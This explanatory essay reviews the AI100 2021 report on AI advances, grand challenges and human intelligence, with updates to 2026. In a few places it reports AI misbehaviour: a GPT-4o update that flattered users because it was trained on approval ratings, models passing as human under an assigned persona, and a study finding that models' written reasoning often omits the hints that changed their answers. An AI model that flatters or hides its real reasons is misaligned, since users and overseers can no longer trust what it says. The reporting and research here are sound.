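# The AI100 2021 report on AI advances, grand challenges and understanding human intelligence

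## What was the 2021 report, and which advances did it count as the most important?

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University project that publishes an expert assessment of AI every five years and plans to continue for at least a century. It grew out of a study of the field's long-term future that Eric Horvitz organized in 2008–09 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to AI100, the questions proved too large for a single study, so Horvitz proposed a century-long program, which Stanford accepted in 2014. A Standing Committee of researchers from computer science, ethics, economics and the social sciences frames the questions and recruits a new panel for each report. The first report came out in September 2016.

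AI100's second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), was written by a panel of 17 chaired by Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University. Most held university posts in computer science, law, sociology and related fields; a few worked at Google, LinkedIn and Sony. They started in the fall of 2020 and, because of the pandemic, never met in person. Their report answers 12 "standing questions", which the Standing Committee wrote so that later panels could answer them again. Horvitz wanted the questions repeated because it takes at least two points to define a line. The report also answers two questions that came out of workshops in 2019, one on predicting human behavior and one on AI in care work.

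The preface describes the report's view as an "insider's" perspective, which is fair. The report is expert judgement with citations, not a systematic review of the literature or a survey of researchers. The acknowledgments thank the committee's chair, Peter Stone, for negotiating solutions where panel members disagreed, so readers see the agreed wording but not the disagreements. The footnotes cite journal papers, but also news stories, company pages and at least one tweet. Each technical statement is therefore only as reliable as its source, and two in the answer on advances are wrong or misleading.

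AI100's third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, appeared on 10 November 2026, so the comparison the design called for is now possible. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired its panel of 12. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the members include Peter Norvig, Sara Hooker and Toby Walsh. Walsh also sat on the 2021 panel.

### Language models

AI100's answer to its second standing question, *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?*, surveys the field without ranking the advances. It reports major progress since 2016 in almost every standard sub-area of AI, and covers language, vision, games, robotics, cars, health, finance and recommendations. It comes closest to a ranking when it attributes most of the visible advances to machine learning, especially deep learning and reinforcement learning with large amounts of data and computing power.

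Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple function to the next layer. A training algorithm runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Most of a network's parameters are these weights.

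A language model learns from text in this way, and the text needs no labels. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. If the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after "The capital of France is", the penalty is 0.69; at 0.05 it is 3.0. Over a text of T tokens, training minimizes the average:

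−(1/T) Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

Grammar and facts about capitals both help with this prediction, so training stores both in the weights. To write, the program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The panel also lists BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns a variant of this prediction task by filling in hidden words in a passage from the context on both sides. This suits BERT more to classifying and searching text than to writing it.

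The panel called the progress here a major leap. It noted that several models could produce news stories, poems, fiction and computer code that readers often could not tell from human work. It also wrote that the models had billions of parameters and could process unprecedented quantities of data, "over one trillion words for GPT-3, for example". That figure does not match the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported training on 300 billion tokens, drawn from a pool of about 500 billion. At roughly three-quarters of an English word per token, that makes some 225 billion words, less than a quarter of the panel's number. The mistake probably comes from a sentence in the same paper that puts Common Crawl, the web archive from which OpenAI filtered most of its data, at nearly a trillion words. "Billions of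 parameters" is also imprecise, since the larger version of BERT had 340 million. Neither error damages the panel's argument, and training sets soon passed a trillion words anyway. Meta trained Llama 3, in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

The panel had more substantial reservations about question answering. Models had passed the human score on benchmarks that the panel described as large quizzes, with questions like "Where was Beyoncé born?" But the panel said the models did this by exploiting spurious correlations in the tests, and that they remained well below human competence on questions people naturally ask. The panel cites *SpanBERT* (Joshi and colleagues, 2020) for the superhuman scores. Its model scored 94.6 against a human 91.2 on the first version of the Stanford quiz SQuAD, but slightly below the human score on the second version, which includes questions that the passage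 does not answer. Other systems had passed the human score on the second version by the time the panel wrote.

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested the effect of spurious correlations by adding one distracting sentence to each SQuAD passage. The sentence resembled the question but did not change the right answer, and it would not confuse a person. The average score of 16 published models fell from 75 to 36. The models had learned to find a phrase that looked like the question and take the nearest name or date, which works well on the unaltered test.

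From such evidence, the panel concluded more broadly that the models "do not exhibit deep understanding" of the texts they process, and that this fundamentally limited their use in sensitive applications. It wrote that using them skillfully meant finding situations where incomplete mastery still had value. It also named two practical problems: good data was scarce for languages with few speakers, and bias was hard to find and remove. The claim about quizzes was testable and well supported, but the panel gave no test for its claim about understanding, so later results can weaken that second claim but cannot settle it.

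Five years later, the 2026 panel lists mathematics, software development and the creative industries as fields that AI is already transforming, although people had believed all of them to be beyond its reach, according to Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from a sister project at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), puts AI above the human baseline on several benchmarks. On OSWorld, which tests whether a program can carry out tasks on an ordinary computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, AI systems had an accuracy of 66.3% in 2025, compared with roughly 5% a year earlier. People still did better, at 72.35%. Because accuracy rose so much in one year, the 2025 figure is probably a minimum for late 2026.

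The same index tracks Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In 2026 the top American model scored 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464. Arena's points work like chess ratings, so the 39-point gap means the American model would win about 56% of the votes between the two. The 2021 panel's worry about tests also remains. The index's chapter on capabilities, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), reports growing questions about the reliability of benchmarks and says that models improve faster than researchers can build tests for them.

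### Images

Only one technique in the panel's answer gets the words "major breakthrough", and it is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014, two years before the period under review. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator, D, takes an image and computes the probability that it is a real photograph and not one of the generator's. Both networks work on one quantity:

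V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image and E stands for the average over many examples. V is high when the discriminator gives real images a probability near 1 and generated ones a probability near 0. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator's weights to raise V and, with the discriminator held fixed, adjusting the generator's weights to lower it. The generator's adjustments are worked out from the discriminator's calculation, which shows how to change the pixels to make a fake look more real. As the fakes improve, the discriminator has to detect subtler differences, which then guide the generator. In theory the process ends when generated images match real ones so closely that D gives every image a probability of 0.5. In practice the two networks are hard to keep in balance, and the generator can settle on a narrow range of images that fool the discriminator.

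The panel mentioned a useful application, artificial medical images that enlarge the data sets for training diagnostic systems, and a harmful one, deepfakes. It noted that skilled artists could insert a person into a video decades ago, but that automation had made this easy enough to use for "revenge porn" and false identities. To show how far image generation had come, the panel printed pictures of a stained-glass window with a blue strawberry, which OpenAI's DALL-E had made from a written description. A web search found blue strawberries and stained-glass windows with red strawberries, but no stained-glass window with a blue one. The panel took this as a sign that DALL-E was composing new images rather than retrieving old ones.

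DALL-E made these pictures with a discrete variational autoencoder and a transformer, although the caption's remark about integrating "GAN technology for generating images" with transformer technology for text gives the impression that it contained a GAN. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh et al., 2021) describes how the system worked. The autoencoder compresses each picture into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 8,192. The transformer, which has 12 billion parameters, takes a text prompt and predicts the 1,024 image tokens one after another, as a language model predicts words. The autoencoder then turns the tokens back into pixels. OpenAI's announcement, which the caption cites, had called DALL-E a version of GPT-3.

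This error matters more than the one about GPT-3's training data, because it hid where image generation was going. By September 2021 GANs were already losing their lead to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image step by step and can then generate a new image from pure noise. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI had published *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* that May. Diffusion and token prediction went on to power the generators that the public took up. When OpenAI put a token-predicting image generator into ChatGPT in March 2025, users made more than 700 million pictures with it in about a week. Although the 2021 panel backed the wrong technique, it was right about the social effect. The 2026 panel concluded, in Smith's summary, that synthetic images, audio and video have ended a century-old assumption that recordings are inherently trustworthy evidence.

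The panel reported that training image-recognition systems on ImageNet, a standard collection of over 14 million photographs, had become 100 times faster in three years. It described YOLO, which detects objects in images as they arrive, as widely used in video surveillance and important for mobile robots. YOLO's creator had by then abandoned the work because of its military and privacy implications, and some companies had suspended their face-recognition services.

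### Games without human teachers

The other method the panel singled out was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from reward and punishment. Games suit this method because the final score supplies the reward. DeepMind, a London laboratory, first trained its program AlphaGo to imitate moves from human games, and AlphaGo went on to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. But its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and played randomly at first.

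A single network takes a board position and computes a probability for each legal move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v, on a scale from −1 to 1. Before every move the program searches ahead, following 1,600 lines of play from the current position. At each branch it picks the move with the highest sum of two terms. One is the average estimate from earlier lines through that move. The other is a bonus, larger for moves that the network considers likely and smaller for moves that the search has already visited often. The program then chooses its actual move according to the visit counts, π, plays the game out against itself, and records the result, z, as +1 or −1. Training adjusts the network to reduce

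(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first part pulls the estimate toward the real outcome, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities toward those of the search. Because network and search together usually find better moves than the network alone, each round of games supplies slightly better examples than the round before.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reported that after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero used the same method for chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and overtook Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after about four hours of training on thousands of Google's specialized chips. The panel's phrase "expert-level" understates these results, since no human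 could compete. The phrase "a single network architecture" is accurate but easy to misread, because DeepMind used the same design for every game but trained a separate network for each.

The panel also listed wins over people in StarCraft II, Quake III, poker and a simulated jet-fighter duel. These contests involve hidden information or many players, and self-play alone was not enough for them. DeepMind's StarCraft II player, for example, first learned from replays of human games. Pure self-play like AlphaZero's needs exact rules and a clear winner, and few tasks outside games have either.

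### Robots, cars and everyday applications

The panel was more cautious about robotics. Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, could run and do backflips; the same company's four-legged Spot carried light materials on construction sites; and industrial arms could pick overlapping objects out of a pile at practical speeds. The panel warned against crediting all of this to recent AI, because Boston Dynamics' machines combined newer learning techniques with painstaking engineering and classical control theory of the kind used in autopilots. Cassie, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics and Oregon State University, did use deep reinforcement learning to walk and run. The panel concluded that most types of robot remained "lab-bound" while vision and language systems were already commonplace, and that delivery robots were still prone to mistakes in unmapped places.

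Hopes in 2016 had been highest for self-driving cars. The 2021 panel wrote that the optimistic predictions of rapid progress had not come true. It explained that the cars had to be exceptionally safe in complex surroundings, which made the problem harder and more expensive than forecasters had expected. Driverless cars were operating in a few places where conditions made it easy, such as Phoenix, with its mild weather and undemanding roads, and an area outside Beijing where remote drivers could take over through a 5G connection.

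That was an accurate picture of 2021, but self-driving cars have since moved into places where driving is harder. In August 2023, Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, won California's permission to charge for rides without a safety driver in San Francisco, which has fog, hills and dense traffic. It was giving over 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 a week across six American metropolitan areas. The service still operated only in defined zones within those areas. Self-driving taxis had become an ordinary business within cities, but the private car that drives itself anywhere, which optimists had promised in 2016, had not arrived.

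The other advances the panel listed were in health, finance and recommender systems, and mostly applied existing methods to new areas. Some image-reading systems rivaled expert pathologists and radiologists, and hospitals had begun to use scores that predict which patients will get worse. Lenders had partly automated their decisions, and Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund used deep learning to monitor its fund managers. Almost all recommender systems had come to use neural networks, and concern about polarization and filter bubbles was growing.

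### What the panel missed, and what it could not have known

The 2026 panel's list of advances is much shorter. According to Smith, the panel attributes the main advances in generative AI to scaling, the use of ever more computation and data. It places the current frontier in reasoning and in "inference-time compute", the computation a model uses to work through a problem before it answers. It also counts the transformation of science as a major change, citing the 2024 Nobel Prizes in Physics and Chemistry.

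Half of that chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind for AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. AlphaFold's second version had won the field's blind prediction contest by a wide margin in late 2020, and *Nature* published the method in July 2021, two months before the panel reported. AlphaFold's absence is the most surprising gap in the 2021 answer, since the text on advances mentions "basic life science research" in passing but does not name the system.

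The other large omission is the transformer, the network design underlying GPT-3, BERT and DALL-E. Google researchers published it in 2017, within the five years the panel covered. The panel referred to it only in the caption about the blue strawberries, and praised the older GAN in the main text. It also left out the finding in the title of the GPT-3 paper, that a large enough model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. Both were already in print, and a panel with more specialists in large language models might well have included them, though many able researchers in 2021 still regarded GPT-3 as a curiosity.

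Other developments were unforeseeable. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity surprised even the company. Reasoning models, which reached the public in 2024, came from applying reinforcement learning to language models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The 2021 panel had described reinforcement learning and language models separately, but no published result yet showed how much combining them would achieve. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had shown in January 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as computation grows. A forecaster could have extrapolated that curve, but no one knew how to infer from it which abilities would appear or when. The 2026 panel also excuses its predecessors, observing that few people predicted where AI would be today. It expects to do no better itself, and writes that "this report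 will be out of date by the time you read it," a line that Constantin quotes.

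## Which grand challenges did the panel name, and which have been met?

A grand challenge is an ambitious goal meant to direct research, with or without an exact test of success. AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?* begins with the goals that Raj Reddy, a speech-recognition pioneer at Carnegie Mellon University, set for the field in a 1988 address. The panel judged that researchers had fully or significantly solved four of them: a world-champion chess machine, a translating telephone, a car that avoids accidents, and a "self-organizing system" that reads a textbook and answers questions about it. The panel listed two others as open: mathematical discovery, and a self-replicating system in which a few machine tools make other tools from local raw materials.

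Nobody disputes that the chess challenge was met when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The other verdicts depend on the standard used. Reddy had wanted self-driving cars to cut the rate of deaths in car accidents by 80 to 90%. Mani (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence’s Grand Challenges*, pointed out that American road deaths per mile fell by only 51% between 1988 and 2018, partly because of airbags, seat belts and less drunk driving. Mani judged the self-driving car challenge to be a little over halfway met. Reddy (2019), in *Grand Challenges of AI*, considered it settled in 2005, when five driverless vehicles finished an off-road course. He applied a stricter standard to translation than the panel did. His list of unfinished work included speech translation between any two of the top 100 languages with less than 5% error, while the panel cited a feature of Google Assistant as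 its evidence.

For the textbook challenge, Reddy accepted a result from the Allen Institute for AI, whose program Aristo had scored 90.7% on New York's eighth-grade science exam. Searching a body of text produced a score of 58.1%, adding reasoning methods raised it to 72.2%, and adding language models raised it to 90.7%. But Aristo answered only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, and the 1988 example was a first-year physics textbook. The panel cited GPT-3 instead and conceded in a footnote that the challenge was only partially solved.

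Both verdicts now seem better supported. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the 57-subject exam in that footnote, and leading models have since passed 90%. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Reddy wanted a reduction of that size, but this result covers only one company's fleet, not all driving in the country.

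### The trouble with measurable goals

Reddy's definition of a grand challenge requires "distinct metrics". The 2021 panel kept such challenges but argued that the most inspiring goal may be one that lacks such metrics, building machines that cooperate smoothly with people and make decisions in line with people's changing values. It warned that research tuned too closely to benchmarks can lead away from that goal, and supported the warning with a result from economics. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, took the lead on this answer, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New report from AI100 Study Panel examines biggest promises* (2021).

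In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. In a simplified version, a researcher divides ten hours between raising a test score (a hours) and checking whom the system fails (b hours). The laboratory pays a bonus r for each hour's worth of score and nothing for the checking. The researcher's pay is r × a, so with any positive bonus the researcher earns the most by choosing a = 10 and b = 0. If the laboratory's real benefit is a × b, an even split would produce a benefit of 25, but the bonus reduces it to zero. A flat salary can work better because it gives the researcher no reason to neglect the checking.

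The panel's main example is bias. Researchers who aimed only for accuracy on available data sets did not investigate whom the data represented, or which errors did the most harm. In a study the panel cites, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify gender from photographs of faces. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, a difference that cannot be seen in a single accuracy figure.

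The argument holds only where the measured and unmeasured tasks compete for effort, and sometimes they don't. Predicting the next word is a very narrow target, yet training models to do it better also improved their ability to translate, summarize and write working code. But the old problem has reappeared in AI models. A research agenda from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, compares AI misalignment to principal-agent problems in economics because developers specify imperfect proxies for what they want, and models fill the gaps in unintended ways. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and traced the fault partly to a training signal based on thumbs-up ratings, which measure approval, something much easier to count than honesty.

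Tests also keep becoming too easy for the models. The United Nations University's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us* notes a 30-point gain in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that its makers meant to stay hard for years. Stanford HAI finds that, with the top models so close in score, companies compete more on cost, reliability and practical usefulness. Those qualities are closer to what the panel wanted researchers to value, although customers caused the change.

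### The Turing test

In Alan Turing's 1950 version of the test, an interrogator exchanges written questions and answers with a woman and a machine imitating a woman, and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if it does as well as a man would at the same imitation. The modern version requires conversation so fluent and well informed that people mistake the machine for a human. In 2021 the panel judged that GPT-3 could write convincing text but was unreliable, especially in long passages and in conversation. It also found that chatbots easily produced hateful remarks where a socially competent person would not.

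Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran the best controlled test in 2025. Each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was human. The 284 participants played 1,023 games. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to act as a shy young person who knew internet slang, participants picked it over the real person in 73% of its games. Guessing would give 50%. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, was picked in 56% of its games. GPT-4o was picked in 21%, slightly less than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, at 23%. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 was picked in 36% of its games, so its success depended on acting as well as on fluency.

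That settles the popular version of the test, at least for short chats. The panel had already proposed replacing it, because machines that trick people do real harm. The new goal would be a machine that communicates fluently without being mistaken for a human. Current models are fluent enough, so the remaining problem is mostly disclosure. The EU proposal that the panel cited became law in 2024 and includes a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. But operators can leave the notice out. In 2025, moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that University of Zurich researchers had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there without telling the members.

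Barbara Grosz, a pioneer of communication between people and machines, had proposed a harder test in 2012. A machine must work with a team over the long term, in an uncertain and changing environment, and behave so that its teammates "will not notice that it is not human". It only has to act sensibly enough not to baffle them, and Grosz did not want it to deceive them. Five-minute chats reveal little about this ability. Anthropic came closer to such a test in 2025, when it let a Claude model run a small office shop for about a month. The model set prices and found suppliers, but at one point it told staff that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Models have improved a great deal since, and experiments now need to be long enough to catch such lapses. In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a similar "Turing-AGI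 Test", in which a machine has to do several days of computer work as well as a skilled professional.

### RoboCup

RoboCup's goal is a team of fully autonomous robots that can beat the World Cup champions at soccer by 2050. An alternative goal is a championship team that combines humans and robots. Researchers from more than 35 countries take part, and the competition has added leagues for robots in homes, factories and disaster zones. The choice of this challenge reflects the panel's membership. Hiroaki Kitano, one of its 17 members, helped found RoboCup and wrote the paper behind the AI Scientist challenge. In 2021 the panel described play as "far from real-world soccer". The best robots occasionally scored against a team of researchers in ordinary clothes.

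Machine learning has improved the robot players since then. In 2024, a Google DeepMind team reported that knee-high humanoids had learned one-on-one soccer by reinforcement learning in simulation, then played it on a real pitch. They walked 181% faster than with hand-written controls and took 63% less time to get up from a fall. Games between full-size robots are still slow. In Beijing in June 2025, a Tsinghua University team won a three-a-side match between autonomous humanoids 5–3, and staff carried two fallen robots off on stretchers. RoboCup's target, now 24 years away, is therefore the least advanced of the four, and the only one that depends on hardware as much as on software.

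### The mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives high-school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. The challenge is to build an AI system that wins a gold medal. According to the panel, the system must work within the same time limits as the students and write proofs that an automated checker can verify in 10 minutes, about as long as a human judge needs. The organizers' published rules were stricter, requiring open-source code released before the contest and giving no credit for partial solutions.

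In 2024, Google DeepMind's programs AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. But people had first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

In July 2025 two systems earned gold-medal scores under the students' rules instead. An advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five problems for 35 points, working in ordinary language within the time limits. The olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, and three former medalists marked OpenAI's. Harmonic, a California company, announced Lean proofs of the same five problems nearly two weeks after the contest. ByteDance, which had earned a silver-medal score in Lean that summer, reported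 in December that a new version could prove the five in 16.5 hours, compared with the nine hours students had. The challenge as most people understood it was met in 2025, four years after the panel called it open. None of these systems met every original rule, since the two that kept to the time limits needed human graders.

### The AI Scientist

Kitano's challenge is to build, by 2050, an AI system that does research on its own and makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize "or other relevant recognition". The system must also choose research goals, design experiments, recognize a significant result and explain why it matters. The panel listed the challenge as open. It cited AlphaFold, which its answer on advances does not mention, as an example of what such loosely defined goals can inspire.

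AI has now made a mathematical discovery at the required level. Linford (2026), in *AI agents solve Navier-Stokes with a checkable proof*, reported in September that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, with a proof that Lean verified. The problem was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always stays smooth or can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer since 2000. According to *1万のAIエージェントがミレニアム懸賞問題を解決、人間の数学者に残る役割は？* (2026), in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, two mathematicians had worked on the problem for a year with public models and had not solved it. OpenAI's agents, running on an internal model, took days and cost several million dollars.

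The panel said mathematics still lacked a machine that could generate a new and interesting conjecture and then prove it in a way humans understand, which is more demanding than producing a proof alone. A DeepMind collaboration published in December 2021 shows how people and machines divided the work at the time. Mathematicians picked two families of measurements on knots, a neural network found that one predicted the other, and the mathematicians then worked out an exact statement and proved it. By 2026 machines could do the proving, but OpenAI's success is no evidence that they can pick the question, because people had chosen that problem long before.

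People and AI have divided the work similarly in biology. Mani describes how a neural network searched a library of existing drug compounds and picked out halicin, a molecule unlike known antibiotics that killed bacteria in dishes and in mice. Researchers had decided to look for an antibiotic and supplied the examples. In 2025 the nonprofit FutureHouse let its system Robin make more of the decisions. Asked about dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, Robin proposed a mechanism to target, suggested drugs and planned the experiments, which people carried out. It analyzed the results and settled on ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma. Robin did choose the research strategy, but people had named the disease, and no trial had yet shown that the drug helps patients with it.

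Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, has gone furthest in letting a machine choose its own research question. Its AI Scientist-v2 formed hypotheses about machine learning, ran the experiments and wrote three papers for a 2025 conference workshop. Reviewers scored one of them high enough to accept, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. That paper reported a negative result of modest interest. Kitano's challenge requires a machine to make a great discovery on a question it chose itself, and so far machines have made one only on a question that people chose.

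### Three challenges without a finish line

The panel counted three other problems among the most inspiring, although none has a competition or a clear-cut test. The first is generalizability, a system's ability to apply what it learned in one task to a new one. The panel accepted that performance improves predictably with more data and larger models, but expected further progress to require learning from a few examples and by analogy, probably with help from symbolic reasoning.

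François Chollet's ARC puzzles test this ability quite directly. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 solved none. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% in December 2024, after training on the public puzzles and using an enormous amount of computation. Chollet's team published a harder set in March 2025. Most models scored in the low single digits on it, but within a year Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%. Progress elsewhere has been uneven. Two months after the olympiad golds of 2025, the best model got 13% right on a test of reading analog clocks, while people got 89%. Learning from few examples has also become a practical need. According to Constantin, the 2026 panel finds that developers are running short of new, high-quality data.

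Causality, the second problem, is about the difference between predicting an outcome and knowing what an action would change. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are mildly ill and half severely. Doctors give a drug to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones. With the drug, 90% of mild and 50% of severe patients recover; without it, 80% and 40%. The drug helps everyone. But most patients who receive it are severely ill, so only 58% of them recover, against 72% of the others. A system trained to predict recovery would correctly expect worse results from patients on the drug. To find the effect of giving it to everybody, one has to weight each group by its share of all patients:

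P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The same sum without the drug gives 0.60. The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl, whom the panel cites, and marks an intervention rather than an observation. The panel said machine learning had only limited capacity for this kind of knowledge, and left open whether text alone could supply it.

Early tests of causal reasoning in language models gave mixed results. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 could tell which of two familiar quantities causes the other, such as altitude and temperature, 97% of the time. The same year Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave 17 models lists of correlations between unnamed variables and asked what caused what. The models did little better than chance, which suggests that they had learned many causal facts from text but not how to derive new ones. Since then, models have become much stronger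 and now run their own experiments, so they no longer depend on text alone. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that any agent that copes well with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, which connects causal reasoning to generalizability.

The third challenge is normativity, the ability to read human norms and adapt to them as they change. The panel thought it naive to expect a fixed core of universal values that engineers could build in. Even "do not kill" has exceptions that differ between societies, and road designers accept some deaths in exchange for faster traffic. Reading norms has turned out to be easier than the panel feared. In 2025 Pontus Strimling and colleagues asked GPT-4.5 to predict how appropriate Americans, on average, would find 555 everyday scenarios, such as a particular behavior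 at a job interview. Its predictions were closer to the average than any participant's. But the study covered only one country, and predicting an average doesn't resolve disagreements between groups.

The panel also distinguished explanation from justification. If a bank's program refuses a loan, an explanation names the facts that lowered the applicant's score. A justification shows that the law and the community's standards allow the bank to count those facts against a person, and independent reviewers must be able to check it. Models still struggle to explain their answers. In 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. A reviewer could hardly judge whether a decision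 was justified if the explanation left out what caused it.

In Smith's summary, the 2026 panel's takeaway on grand challenges is that AI is speeding up research but also raising many new scientific grand challenges "that demand attention". Two other takeaways relate to normativity: the public has had little say in how companies develop and deploy AI, and governments have reached little consensus on how to govern it. Better models will not fix either problem, because someone still has to decide whose norms a system should follow when people disagree.

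## What did the panel say had been learned about human intelligence?

AI100's fourth standing question, *SQ4. How much have we progressed in understanding the key mysteries of human intelligence?*, is about people, and AI comes into it mostly as a tool or a comparison. The panel says psychologists once treated intelligence as a general capacity to process information, which tests could measure, but that this view is now rare. Researchers now ask how people adapt and succeed, including how they read other people's intentions, use emotions to guide decisions and work in groups.

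The emphasis on groups partly reflects the panel's membership. Steven Sloman, a cognitive scientist at Brown University, was one of the 17 members and coauthored the works cited in three of the answer's 26 notes. One of these, the book *The Knowledge Illusion*, argues that most of the knowledge people rely on is in other people's heads.

### What remains of IQ

The AI100 panel argues that a single dimension like IQ does not adequately describe how well people can solve problems, and that empathy, impulse control and storytelling are "just as important". It gives no figures for this, and its note cites a whole handbook rather than a specific part of it.

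The evidence for a general factor is much stronger than the panel's wording suggests. In 1904, Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarize this tendency in a single factor, g, which usually accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in scores. In 2019, Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham found g in most of 97 data sets from 31 non-Western countries. But g leaves a lot unexplained. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined decades of hiring research and cut the estimated correlation between mental tests and job performance from 0.51 to 0.31, below the 0.42 for structured interviews. At 0.31, test scores account for about a tenth of the variation in job performance. The panel was right that IQ is too narrow a measure of intelligence, but psychologists have not given up the general factor.

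### Are groups intelligent?

The panel wrote that a group's performance "does not depend on the IQs of the individual members" and that turn-taking and empathy are better predictors. Its source is *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley et al., 2010), which applied Spearman's method to groups. In the paper's first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip and typed text together, then played checkers against a computer.

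Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. The researchers condensed these results into one score per group, c, which accounted for 43% of the variation. That sounds impressive, but if k tasks all correlate equally at r, the share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With five tasks and r = 0.28 this gives 42%, and it would give 20% even with no correlation, so c describes a modest tendency. But c predicted the checkers results well, with a correlation of 0.52, while the correlation for members' average IQ was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. A second study, with 152 groups of two to five people and an architectural design task, had similar results.

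Across both studies, c correlated at 0.26 with members' social sensitivity and at 0.23 with the proportion of women, who scored higher on social sensitivity. In the groups that wore badges recording who spoke, c correlated at −0.41 with how unevenly members took turns. It correlated at 0.15 with average IQ and at 0.19 with the highest member's IQ. Both of these correlations were small but statistically significant, and Woolley and colleagues wrote that c appears to depend partly on average member intelligence. The panel reported this weak relationship as no relationship. The first study had only 40 groups, too few to show that there was none. Its measured correlation of 0.19 between average IQ and c is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.47.

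Other researchers think the relationship is strong. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people, in which members' IQs explained about 80% of the differences between groups, a correlation of roughly 0.9. They found no benefit from turn-taking or from having more women. If they are right, c is only individual intelligence "writ large", as *High-performing teams* puts it. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson went further the same year. They reanalyzed earlier data, including Woolley's, and argued that the tasks had too little in common to support a general factor, and that a few groups making little effort could create the appearance of one.

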